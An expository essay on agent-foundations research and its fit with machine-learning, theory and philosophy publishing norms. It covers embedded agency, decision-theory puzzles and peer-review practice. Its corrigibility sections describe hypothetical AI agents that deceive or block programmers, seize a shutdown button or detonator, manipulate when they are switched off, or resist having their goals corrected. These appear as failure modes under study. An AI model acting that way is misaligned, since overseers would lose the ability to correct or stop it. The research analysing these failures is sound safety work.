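# Agent-foundations research and the publishing norms of machine learning, theory and philosophy venues

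## Agent foundations research and how academic papers are judged

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what it means for an idealised agent to reason well, choose well and pursue a goal when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. It draws on decision theory, mathematical logic, probability and game theory. Most of its researchers came to it through AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Much of the research aims at "deconfusion", which means replacing a muddled question with concepts clear enough to reason with. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did most of the early work and released much of it as technical reports and forum posts. Some people in the field think no academic outlet would have suited that work.

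### Four classic problems

Decision theory studies which of its options an agent should take. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate the difficulty with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose a computer program plays this game against an exact copy of itself. Neither program can influence the other, so a program using standard causal reasoning would treat its opponent's move as fixed and betray. But the two programs must make the same move, so they can only both betray or both cooperate, and cooperating is better for both. A theory that accounts for this logical link has to define what counts as a copy, and in 2014 nobody had a satisfactory definition. For example, it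 was unclear whether to count the same algorithm written in another programming language, or a program that makes the same move 98% of the time.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too much computation to work out. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a ball drops into a box, and an elaborate machine inside sends it out through one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory explains how to assign a probability to each chute when one does not know which machine the box contains. But someone who has the full blueprint may still have no idea where the ball will come out, and the theory fails in this case because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

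An agent that builds a more capable successor, or turns itself into one, needs a reason to trust the result. Engineers can verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but they can't verify an artificial general that must run a whole war in the same way, because anyone who could work out all its orders in advance would already be as good a general. The builder instead has to argue abstractly that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor's must be too, because the successor reasons the same way. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on such a system cannot prove that a successor relying on the same system reasons soundly.

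Some of these difficulties arise because the agent is part of its world, and the others become harder for the same reason. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a complete model of it. She is made of the same material as the rest of it, which other things can alter, and her choice is itself a fact about that world. Theorists have a good account of Alexei but no comparable account of Emmy. The account of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formula for an ideal agent that weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and picks the actions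 with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not itself computable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

The five-and-ten problem, a small puzzle from the same work, is a fair example of this research. Emmy wants money and may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten, she assigns zero probability to taking the five, so the usual formula for the expected value of taking the five divides zero by zero.

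Defining the agent's choice through logical proof also fails. Suppose the agent is a program that searches for proofs about what each choice pays. It takes the five if it finds a proof that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. If the program found a proof of the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", it would take the five. The first half of the sentence would then be true, and so would the second, because logic counts an if-then statement with a false condition as true. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true, and the program can prove this. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that whenever a system can prove that a proof of some sentence would make it true, the system can prove the sentence. Given enough time, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant make this argument in about a page, without an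 experiment, and it gives readers a reason to think that a natural way of defining choice is broken.

### Who did the work

According to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to reject that assumption, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003 and made agent foundations its focus in 2013. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda followed at the end of 2014, with six supporting papers. MIRI named it "Agent Foundations" only in 2016, to distinguish it from a second agenda the institute was about to pursue in parallel, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

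Yudkowsky was the central figure in MIRI's agent-foundations research until 2013, followed by Benya Fallenstein from 2014 to 2016 and Scott Garrabrant from 2017. Almost all the researchers changed each time. From 2017 to 2020 MIRI put its main effort into newer, engineering-heavy research, and in 2018 it adopted a policy of keeping most new results private. Nate Soares, then MIRI's leader, said the engineering-heavy research had "largely failed". The agent-foundations team continued at the same size, but MIRI did not try to expand it, and in 2023 MIRI turned to policy and public communication. The team left at the end of June 2024 to work independently. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected such work to produce significant results in the time available, and that the leadership had considered and rejected keeping the team as a separately funded group.

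MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) announced a public site for technical posts on the agenda's problems. The team behind the discussion site LessWrong later built its replacement, the Alignment Forum. EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates the beta version to July 2018 and the launch to 29 October 2018. *Embedded Agency* first appeared on the Alignment Forum as one of its introductory series of posts.

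By 2025 the work had spread beyond any single institution, though not very far. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a dialogue among researchers, uses the name for more than "old-school MIRI-type" work in decision theory and logic, and one speaker wonders whether the field should start to look like an ordinary academic one. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* names independent researchers such as Abram Demski and Alex Altair, and lists formal papers by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter beside forum essays. It estimates that the learning-theoretic agenda, a neighbouring programme led by Vanessa Kosoy, has three full-time workers, and puts the figure for the reverse engineering of neural networks at 100 to 200. In *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, Iliad invited applications for a conference of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third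 in its series.

The most striking recent sign of academic interest is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Google that also includes researchers with posts at Mila, McGill and ETH Zürich. The paper cites *Embedded Agency* as the source of the shift in viewpoint it formalises. It also relies on reflective oracles, which came from MIRI's circle. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs, even programs that consult the same device, without contradiction. The agents in the paper predict their own actions along with everything else, and can therefore cooperate with a copy of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma. The manuscript is almost 200 pages long, and nearly 70 of those pages are proofs.

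### How a paper is judged

In peer review, researchers advise an editor on whether a paper by others in their area deserves publication. An editor or conference chair may refuse a submitted manuscript at once, which is called desk rejection, or send it to reviewers, usually two to four unpaid volunteers whose names the author does not learn. The reviewers write reports, the author may reply, and someone senior decides. Large conferences have several layers of people involved in that decision. CoRL's *Instruction for Reviews* (2026), written for a robot-learning conference, describes area chairs, senior area chairs and program chairs, who all depend on the reviewers' reports.

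Reviewers certify less than outsiders tend to suppose. On the review form for AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, they rate a paper's soundness, significance and novelty, and justify their ratings. The form also has sections on clarity and relation to prior work. A favourable rating for soundness means that the reviewer found the arguments or experiments adequate to support the claims, but the reviewer need not have repeated the experiments or checked each line of each proof. To rate significance, the reviewer has to guess whether other people in the field will want the result.

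Judging these papers well depends on finding suitable reviewers, and a small field has few. Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly because hardly anyone else was working on them. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, states in its main-track handbook that co-authoring original research in the previous three years is a conflict of interest, as is any tie between a doctoral adviser and a student. The rule is sensible, but it could exclude a good share of the people who know the subject in a community whose specialist conference holds 35. The paper would then go to a reviewer who has to learn the problem as well as judge the solution.

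### Journals, conferences and the rest

Research outlets differ in how quickly they publish, how closely they check papers, and how hiring and promotion committees regard their publications. Practice varies by field, so the entries below are approximate.

| Outlet | Speed | Checking | Value for a career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | Months, sometimes more than a year | Closest; reviewers can demand changes and read the new version | Highest in philosophy; often second to conferences in computer science |
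| Conference | A few months, on fixed dates | Several reviewers, usually one round | Highest in much of computer science; slight in philosophy |
| Workshop | Weeks | Light; organisers look for relevance and promise | Small, but good for early comment and contacts |
| Preprint (a manuscript put online before review) | Days | Basic screening only | Shows who was first and can gather citations; rarely counts as a publication |
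| Forum post | Immediate for members | Votes and comments from whoever reads it | Reputation inside the community; very little in a university |

Journals and most major computer-science conferences are archival, which means that they publish the permanent version of record and the author may not publish the same work elsewhere. Workshops usually aren't archival, so a workshop paper can later be submitted to a conference. MIRI used workshops, and Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's December Newsletter Is Live* (2015) reports that a workshop on AI, ethics and society accepted two MIRI papers. The workshop was part of the 2016 meeting of AAAI, a long-established AI conference.

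When the founders of the Alignment Forum launched it, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that forum posts would get faster and more comprehensive peer review. Between 50 and 100 members could post directly and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. In a survey of 34 early users about which of eight kinds of content they wanted to see most often, new theoretical alignment research of the sort typical of MIRI got the highest average rating, 4.4 out of 5. By its third year, the site held about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, according to AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. Such comments can be expert, and they arrive while the author still remembers the argument. But nobody has to read a given post or record whether its proof holds, so a committee outside the community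 has little evidence for judging the work.

Computer science came to rely on conferences largely because journals were slow. The field was young and its methods dated quickly, so a journal's decision could arrive after researchers had moved on. Conferences began to review full papers and publish them in proceedings, and departments began to count those papers when hiring. Conference review is still fast. MyHuiban's *Conference Information* gives 4 May as the submission date for NeurIPS 2026 and 24 September as the decision date. NeurIPS (2026) allowed four weeks for the main round of reviews, from 29 May to 25 June. It also arranged for 88 papers that had already passed journal review to be presented at its meeting, to bring them more attention.

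A fixed conference date limits how long authors and reviewers can discuss a paper. After the 2025 NeurIPS round, some authors asked why they could not answer objections that area chairs had raised independently of the reviewers. The program chairs replied in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that giving authors a fair chance to respond would add weeks and derail planning for the conference. The main track received 21,575 submissions that year and accepted 5,290, or 24.52%. Under that load, a paper is at a disadvantage if its importance takes a second round of discussion to explain.

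Philosophy had less reason to publish quickly, because an argument about free will does not go out of date in a season. A philosophy paper often improves when a reviewer raises an objection and the author has six months to answer it, and journals allow time for this. Philosophy conferences are mostly for trying out drafts, which are often chosen from an abstract, and a talk at one adds little to a philosopher's record. Depending on the venue, the same manuscript on decision theory can therefore get a four-week review by machine-learning researchers or a year of correspondence with philosophers.

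If a paper on the five-and-ten problem were reviewed using the AISTATS form, a logician could confirm its soundness in an afternoon. Its significance rating would depend on whether the reviewer already cared how an agent should reason about its own choices, and its novelty rating on which literature the reviewer knew. Machine-learning researchers, theorists and philosophers would probably rate the paper differently. Which features of a paper does each kind of venue reward, and does agent-foundations work have them?

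## What deconfusion research produces

Agent-foundations researchers have been fairly open that their main aim is deconfusion rather than theorems or working systems. Soares (2018), writing for MIRI in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, described deconfusion as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten he could not see how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, or what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as lost. By twenty he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out since 1700. Under Cantor's definition, which a student can now learn in an afternoon, two collections have the same size if their members pair off one to one. Adding eight items to an endless list therefore leaves its size unchanged,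 and subtracting one infinity from another has no single answer.

Soares also gave an example from physics. Michael Faraday understood a great deal about electromagnetism but could explain it only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into three lines of mathematics. Soares thought most of MIRI's research was, at best, at the stage of Faraday's notes.

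Mathematicians usually prove theorems inside a model that everybody accepts, so nobody has to ask what a prime number is before proving something new about primes. Deconfusion comes earlier, while people still can't agree on the definitions, and a theorem may then serve mainly to show that a definition is coherent. Soares made this point about logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. He was excited to have any such method at all, because a few years earlier nobody could write one down, even in principle. No particular theorem or algorithm in the paper excited him.

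Philosophical analysis is closer to deconfusion, since philosophers also clarify concepts, typically by testing a definition against cases and against what earlier philosophers wrote. Soares's purpose is more practical. He wants concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" that are precise enough to direct a very powerful system, and he doubts that today's are. A survey reports what researchers already think and can leave their confusion unresolved, while people who speculate keep using the muddled terms. Soares recalled conversations about AI risk from 1998 in which serious people said that the economy was already superintelligent, or that one could just unplug the machine.

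### Problems, definitions, failures and obvious ideas

Deconfusion research sometimes produces open problems that nobody had stated precisely before. One is how a self-improving machine can trust its successor, given the obstacle that Gödel's theorem poses. Earlier discussion of such machines had been vague, and this gave researchers a specific problem to work on.

Other work supplies a definition or a framework. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper, calls an AI system "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists outside correction. The system must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage, and it must preserve all these properties in any new system it builds. Someone who only wants AI to be "controllable" might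 not notice that these are separate requirements.

A failed formalisation can also be informative. The proof-searching program that takes the five-dollar bill shows that an agent needs some way to reason about actions it will not take, and that the ordinary "if-then" of logic does not provide one.

Deconfusion research also produces ideas so simple that they hardly seem like discoveries in hindsight. Soares says MIRI helped develop one of these, the "Gandhi argument". If someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he will refuse it, because he can foresee the killings and does not want them now. By the same reasoning, an agent that chooses actions for their consequences will by default keep its current goals. This is good if the goals are right, but it makes them harder to correct if the agent's makers got them wrong.

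### Utility indifference, step by step

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a very intelligent AI with the wrong goals could defeat the usual first remedy, switching it off. In *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), he imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it was turning against humanity. The AI would just have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which he thought would be only a slight extra difficulty for it.

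Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion. Suppose the AI has a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, and picks the action with the highest expected score. It expects 100 points if it survives and none if it blows up. Armstrong would add 100 points to every outcome in which the explosives go off. The AI then expects 100 either way and has no reason to spend effort on the detonator. In general, he adjusts the score of each outcome with an explosion by comparing outcomes that share the same history up to the moment of detonation. He subtracts the average score of those with an explosion and adds the average score of those without one. The method is attractive because nobody needs to understand the AI's goals or define what turning against humanity would mean.

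Armstrong wanted a quantum measurement to trigger the explosion so that its probability would stay fixed. He knew that if the AI worked out beforehand that the explosion was certain, his formula would divide zero by zero, the same problem Emmy has with the five and the ten. He also warned that an AI able to rewrite itself might find ways to undermine the scheme, though he expected it to keep the correction in most cases.

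Five years later, Armstrong, Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky used a small model to examine the idea in the paper that defined corrigibility. In the model, an agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent observes their choice and acts again. The agent has a utility function *N* for normal operation and another, *S*, that rewards shutting down. The researchers wanted to combine the two into one function *U*. An agent with *U* would shut down when somebody presses the button, take no action to prevent or cause the press, build only helpers and successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue *N*.

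The obvious combination is to use *S* if somebody presses the button and *N* if nobody does. If shutting down then scores too low, the agent gains by deceiving or blocking the programmers. If it scores too high, the agent gains by getting itself shut down, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm them. Indifference removes both incentives by adding a correction *f* to the score whenever the button goes down:

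*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*]

Here *a* is the agent's first action and E stands for an expected value. The correction depends only on the first action, so it can't affect which second action is best, and an agent that sees the button go down does shut down. Adding it makes the pressed and unpressed cases equally valuable on average, which means that

E[*U* | *a*] = E[*N* | no press, *a*]

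In other words, the agent chooses its first action exactly as if nobody will ever press the button.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an explanatory post about the 2015 paper, translates this into a casino game. A gambler divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box he gets. The attendant promises to top up the blue box until it matches the red one. The gambler puts everything into the red box. He has no reason to tamper with the coin or to care what he leaves in the blue box.

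That lack of care causes the first failure. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent could make the machines halt safely on a shutdown signal, but this feature matters only if somebody presses the button, and the agent doesn't care what happens then. If the feature makes things even slightly worse for the agent under *N*, the agent leaves it out, however terrible the result would be under *S*. The agent therefore completely fails the requirement to build only obedient helpers.

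The agent also has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm. An agent of this kind might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in every case but the best.

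Soares and colleagues thought that evaluating hypothetical actions differently might fix the problem with the coin. They were less hopeful about the building site, because the failure there comes from the balancing itself. Armstrong had another version that avoided that failure, but agents using it acted as if they had false beliefs and took bad bets.

This work did not solve the problem, but it made the problem much clearer. The researchers now had five requirements and two specific ways to fail them, and they could see that two of the requirements were in tension. An agent that pursues its normal goal exactly as if the button did not exist will put no resources into staying stoppable, while one that puts staying stoppable above everything else will waste resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. How much an agent should devote to staying stoppable remained an open question.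 The researchers had also found that "shut down" needs its own definition. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it stopped controlling its machines at once, but if it first dismantled its work, parts of the agent would have to stay on for hours or days.

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry on an explanatory site about alignment, credits Armstrong's report with first formulating the problem precisely, but not with solving it, and describes several later attempts. One was to weight *N* at 75% and *S* at 25%, whatever the real chance of a press. If an asteroid were almost certain to hit Earth, an agent built this way would seize the button and commit to pressing it only if the asteroid struck. The asteroid would then have missed in every case without a press, so the agent would score the plan as though it had made a strike unlikely. Armstrong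 and Laurent Orseau had more success with a narrower question, whether learning systems come to resist interruptions. Some standard algorithms don't, but only because they cannot represent an interruption. As late as September 2025, *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (Raemon, 2025) was collecting material on corrigibility, including an account of MIRI's concerted attempt to solve it with the help of some very able people.

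### Why the best ideas may look easy

In 2016, Yudkowsky used this episode to explain how MIRI measured progress, in an email he wrote before experts reviewed three of the institute's papers. Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, includes an excerpt as an appendix. Yudkowsky wrote that progress in AI safety "mainly looks like progress in conceptual clarity". People begin by joking that they want AI to have an off switch but that holding it might be dangerous, and then realise that utility indifference is an open problem. Later somebody solves it for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, and much later somebody makes a version that works with real machine learning. Armstrong's proposal "completely failed to work", in Yudkowsky's words, but it took people from the joke to the open problem, and a student who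 has seen it fail will not make the same mistake.

Yudkowsky also expected the techniques that eventually matter to have very simple cores, which might take up three paragraphs and which any reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think they could have come up with. He compared them to causal models, where the central concept is simple but Judea Pearl's results about it are hard to prove. When MIRI's current solution looked difficult, he took this as a sign that the researchers were still flailing. Most technical fields treat difficulty the opposite way, and his standard is risky because many ideas that look obvious really are obvious.

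No work fits his description better than *Embedded Agency*, a long text that mainly organises open problems and solves none of the large ones. Emmy's situation creates several families of problems, including, in Soares's summary, the risk that an agent's own parts work at cross purposes. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Garrabrant groups three problems that had looked separate under "embedded world-models": logical uncertainty, how an agent should learn about a world that contains it, and "ontological crises", in which an agent's picture of the world changes so much that its old goals no longer refer to anything clear. Grouping them amounts to claiming that they are difficult for the same reason, which is that the agent is modelling something larger than itself that it also belongs to. A survey would not have to make this claim, but there is no obvious way to check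 it.

### Telling clarity from the feeling of clarity

Soares admitted that people would have to judge this kind of progress mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. *Deconfusion*, a wiki page from the agent-foundations group Dovetail, goes further, saying that researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable, but that the work "hasn't succeeded yet". Strong intuitions are easy to form, and people can seem unconfused about a false theory, as astrologers do about astrology.

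An outsider might first check whether other people can use a concept. The shutdown problem does well on this test. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a different rule for the agent's choice, others found the flaws in that rule, and a reader of the 2015 paper could rebuild its main results from bets at a casino. Use by others is better evidence when they come from outside the community and want the concept for their own purposes, because a small community can share a confused term. In a comment on Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, which linked to Soares's update, John Maxwell pointed out that MIRI used "optimization" both for finding the maximum of a function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. He thought the two had little in common and that MIRI was confusing itself.

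A good concept should also end some arguments, as Cantor's did. Soares and colleagues gave reasons to drop the popular proposal of simply penalising deception. An agent with something to gain from misleading its programmers will search for ways to influence them that the penalty does not cover. They compare the proposal to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. But their work left open the more basic argument about whether they had clarified the right problem. A commenter on Arbital's entry objected that researchers first studied corrigibility in the hope of an agent with some intellectual humility, which would understand that it might be mistaken, and that indifference treats only the symptoms of lacking that humility.

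Theorems show that the terms are precise enough to reason with. *Corrigibility* contains six, which strengthened "this might go wrong" to "this goes wrong however small the cost and however large the harm". But they are easy theorems, and *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that they follow directly from the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility. Proving them also doesn't show that their definitions describe anything people will build.

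The best evidence is probably a mistake that nobody could have identified without the new concept. In 2010 Armstrong could advise only "great care" with self-improving systems. By 2015 he and his co-authors could say exactly which actions an indifferent agent would take and why they were bad. Anyone with a new proposal can now test it against the building site and coin examples. Arbital's rule of thumb is to be suspicious of any scheme that puts a minus sign in front of a utility function.

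To apply any of these tests, a reader needs to know what the researchers were originally confused about. Soares apologised for explaining this badly in the papers he wrote for academic publication.

### Mathematics, science or neither

In the dialogue *Empirical vs. Mathematical Joints of Nature*, Alex and Elizabeth remarked that agent foundations is more like mathematics than science, so it is unclear what a paradigm for it would be. *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (Altair, 2025) argued that it is neither. Scientists look for theories that explain observations, and mathematicians derive theorems that need not describe anything. Altair is trying to understand real agents by almost purely mathematical means, without yet knowing which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair compares a request for experiments to a request for a soldered prototype, arguing that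 powerful agents do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for study, and that current AI models do not display the phenomenon in question. On this view, researchers lack an understanding of the information they already have. Altair cites the theory of computation as a precedent. As far as Altair can tell, Alan Turing developed it in 1936 without needing experiments to get past any difficulty.

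An anonymous commenter from outside AI safety replied to the post that researchers do have agents to study, namely human beings and AI models that anyone can test cheaply. The critic questioned why anyone should trust a theory of agency that applies to neither when dealing with the first really powerful AI, which Soares himself expects to be a mess of badly connected parts. The critic also thought that Altair's precedent was lucky, because people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't, and because computation may be one of the few intuitive ideas that formalise neatly. On this view, a researcher who never tests a theory could go on proving correct theorems about the wrong thing indefinitely.

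Another commenter, aysja, answered below Altair's post that Einstein's thought experiments, several of Galileo's concepts and Turing's machines all came from this sort of thinking, and that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic replied that such ideas lasted only because scientists later checked them and threw out the failures. That seems right, but it supports testing ideas at some point, which Altair had never opposed. Altair answered that "experiments" had not meant all contact with reality, and described worrying constantly about whether assumptions matched the world and intending to test any theory strong enough to make claims. "But I don't even have one yet", Altair added, after a little over three years of work, and would not be surprised if it took a few more.

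The critic had quoted Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who once argued that simple equations work much better for the motion of planets than for sociology or investing. Ngo replied in the discussion that his position had changed dramatically and he now wanted people to treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science*, a reply to Altair from November 2025, still described the nature of the field as unsettled.

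Utility indifference gives some idea of how far argument can go without experiments. Armstrong and his co-authors needed only proofs to show that a plausible proposal fails. But their proofs are about agents that maximise expected utility, and Soares and colleagues thought it quite likely that the eventual framework for corrigibility would look nothing like theirs. Somebody has to examine real AI systems to find out whether they are similar enough to the model for the result to matter.

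## What machine-learning conferences count as a contribution

The three leading general conferences in machine learning are NeurIPS, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Their written rules on what counts as a contribution are much broader than outsiders often assume, and NeurIPS broadened its own further in 2026. A paper does not have to beat earlier methods on a benchmark, which is a fixed task and score for comparing methods. Most agent-foundations research could never do that, because nobody can run a definition of corrigibility on a test set.

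### The written rules

In 2026, ICML reviewers rated each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation, significance and originality, and gave it an overall score from 1 to 6. Either theoretical analysis or experiments can support a paper's claims, and ICML told reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact. Originality can come from combining old ideas in a new way or removing a restrictive assumption in earlier theory.

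ICLR asks its reviewers what problem a paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and properly placed in the literature, whether the results support the claims, and whether the work adds enough new knowledge to be valuable to the community. It also tells them that a lack of state-of-the-art results, meaning the best scores so far, is not in itself a reason to reject a paper.

The criteria for overall scores still favor papers with experiments. NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) gave "limited evaluation" as the only example of a reason to reject a technically solid borderline paper. In 2026, ICML used the same phrase as its example of a weakness in a paper that only just deserves acceptance, and reserved its top score for papers with strong evaluation. In machine learning, "evaluation" usually means running a method on data, though a generous reviewer could count a careful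 proof.

NeurIPS (2026) asked main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, or Negative Results. All five use the same review form, but reviewers interpret the criteria differently for each, and a paper's type cannot change after submission. NeurIPS told reviewers not to penalise Theory papers for lacking experiments, and to examine the core arguments closely enough to be highly confident in the results.

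Besides progress on established problems, NeurIPS listed "Novel Abstractions and Formulations" as a way for Theory papers to be significant, because a good abstraction gives researchers a new vocabulary for whatever they are studying. This sounds a lot like deconfusion and suits agent-foundations research well. However, the main contribution of a Theory paper still has to come through analysis and proofs, so a new definition needs theorems to go with it. These rules are also very recent, and MIRI's researchers had no such category when they were deciding where to send their work in the 2010s.

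### What reviewers and readers reward

ICLR's reviewer guide includes two real reviews as models. The favourable one is about an algorithm for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it. The reviewer questions whether two theorems are new, says they could not verify one step of a proof, and asks for four improvements to the experiments. In the unfavourable review, of another reinforcement-learning algorithm, the reviewer asks eleven questions about missing experimental details and objects that no experiment in the paper shows that the problem it addresses exists.

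Both papers proposed algorithms and made claims about their performance, so these demands were fair. But a new reviewer who learned from these examples might well make the same demands of other papers. A request to demonstrate the problem by experiment would rule out *Corrigibility*, because it is about a future agent capable enough to resist its programmers.

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues, examines how successful authors argue for their own work. A line-by-line annotation of 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 identified 59 values. The most common were performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work, and novelty. Only 15 of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and only one discussed possible harm. The sample predates today's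 language models and was chosen by citations, which may differ from what reviewers would accept. It is still good evidence of what machine-learning authors expected readers to care about.

*Peer Review as Goal Alignment*, presented in August 2026, also found evidence that peer review reinforces the field's existing norms, goals and benchmarks. The study used software to extract topics from thousands of reviewer reports at a major computer-science conference and compared the topics with the reviewers' ratings. A correlation between topics and ratings can't establish why a particular reviewer disliked a particular paper, but the finding suggests that papers proposing a new goal may have a harder time in review.

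Machine-learning conferences often give their highest honours to mathematical work. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report that the organisers narrowed 53 candidates to 22, from which a committee chose two outstanding papers and five honourable mentions. One of the outstanding papers concerned diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps. It proved that the number of steps need grow only very slowly as the required accuracy increases. An honourable mention went to a proof about "grokking", in which a model fits its training data early but learns to generalise only much later. The proof covers a linear model, far simpler than any system in use, and the committee praised it as a useful toy version.

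So ICML will honour a theorem about a toy model. But researchers had already seen grokking in their own networks, and the diffusion result concerned a tool that many of them use every day. The organisers also looked for interest "beyond a niche subcommunity" when drawing up the shortlist. Similarly, under a checklist that ICML has given to authors, papers on new problems should interest the conference's readers "at the time the paper is written", which the five-and-ten problem probably would not.

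The size of these conferences makes it harder to get a patient reading. Dudík (2026) reports in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that ICML 2026 involved over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel (2026) puts submissions to NeurIPS 2026 at around 40,000, roughly twice the previous year's number. Raffel links the growth to AI agents that can produce a plausible workshop paper in a few hours, and worries that acceptance will soon carry hardly any information about a paper's quality. Reviewers with many such papers to read have good reason to prefer those that are quick to check.

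### Why the field trusts benchmarks

Benchmarks took hold in part because they let people who had no reason to trust one another compare their work. American government funding for speech recognition and machine translation shrank after the 1960s, when critics such as John Pierce of Bell Labs complained that researchers could not show real progress. In the 1980s Charles Wayne, a manager at the defence research agency DARPA, revived the funding by giving all the teams the same task and data. A neutral body then scored their systems on examples the teams had not seen.

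Researchers benchmark machine-learning models by splitting data into a training set and a test set, doing whatever they like with the training set, and ranking the models on the test set. They don't have to agree on a theory of why a method works, or even have one. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains why this procedure works as well as it does.

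Beating other methods on a shared test can change a field's opinions quickly. Many computer-vision researchers had little interest in neural networks in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered one in a contest to label photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of images. Their system's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. Sceptics could see that the result was important without knowing the winners or following their reasoning. A referee with a low opinion of neural networks could have dismissed a purely theoretical argument for them.

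Statisticians had good reason to expect the recipe to fail, because models that thousands of people tune against the same test set for years should end up fitted to its quirks. Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this in 2019 by building a new ImageNet test set by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Hardt takes such results to mean that a benchmark's rankings are much more trustworthy than its scores, and researchers need rankings to choose between methods.

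Benchmarks help protect judgements of a paper from the influence of its author's reputation. This is a strong argument for them, and it should trouble people in agent foundations, where the community is so small that reputation can easily influence judgements about whether a question has become clearer. But a benchmark needs a task that everybody accepts as a fair measure, and researchers in agent foundations still disagree about what the task is. A theorem offers some of the same protection, because a stranger can check it without trusting its author.

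### Theorems about agents that got in

The conferences have accepted several papers on questions close to agent foundations. Stuart Armstrong, who proposed utility indifference, and Sören Mindermann wrote one of them, *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (NeurIPS 2018). It concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which aims to have a machine infer what a person wants from how they act.

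Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the behaviour. If a man keeps losing at chess, he may want to win but play badly, he may want to lose and be good at it, or he may have no preference and move out of habit. All three explanations fit every move he makes, so watching more games will not show which is right.

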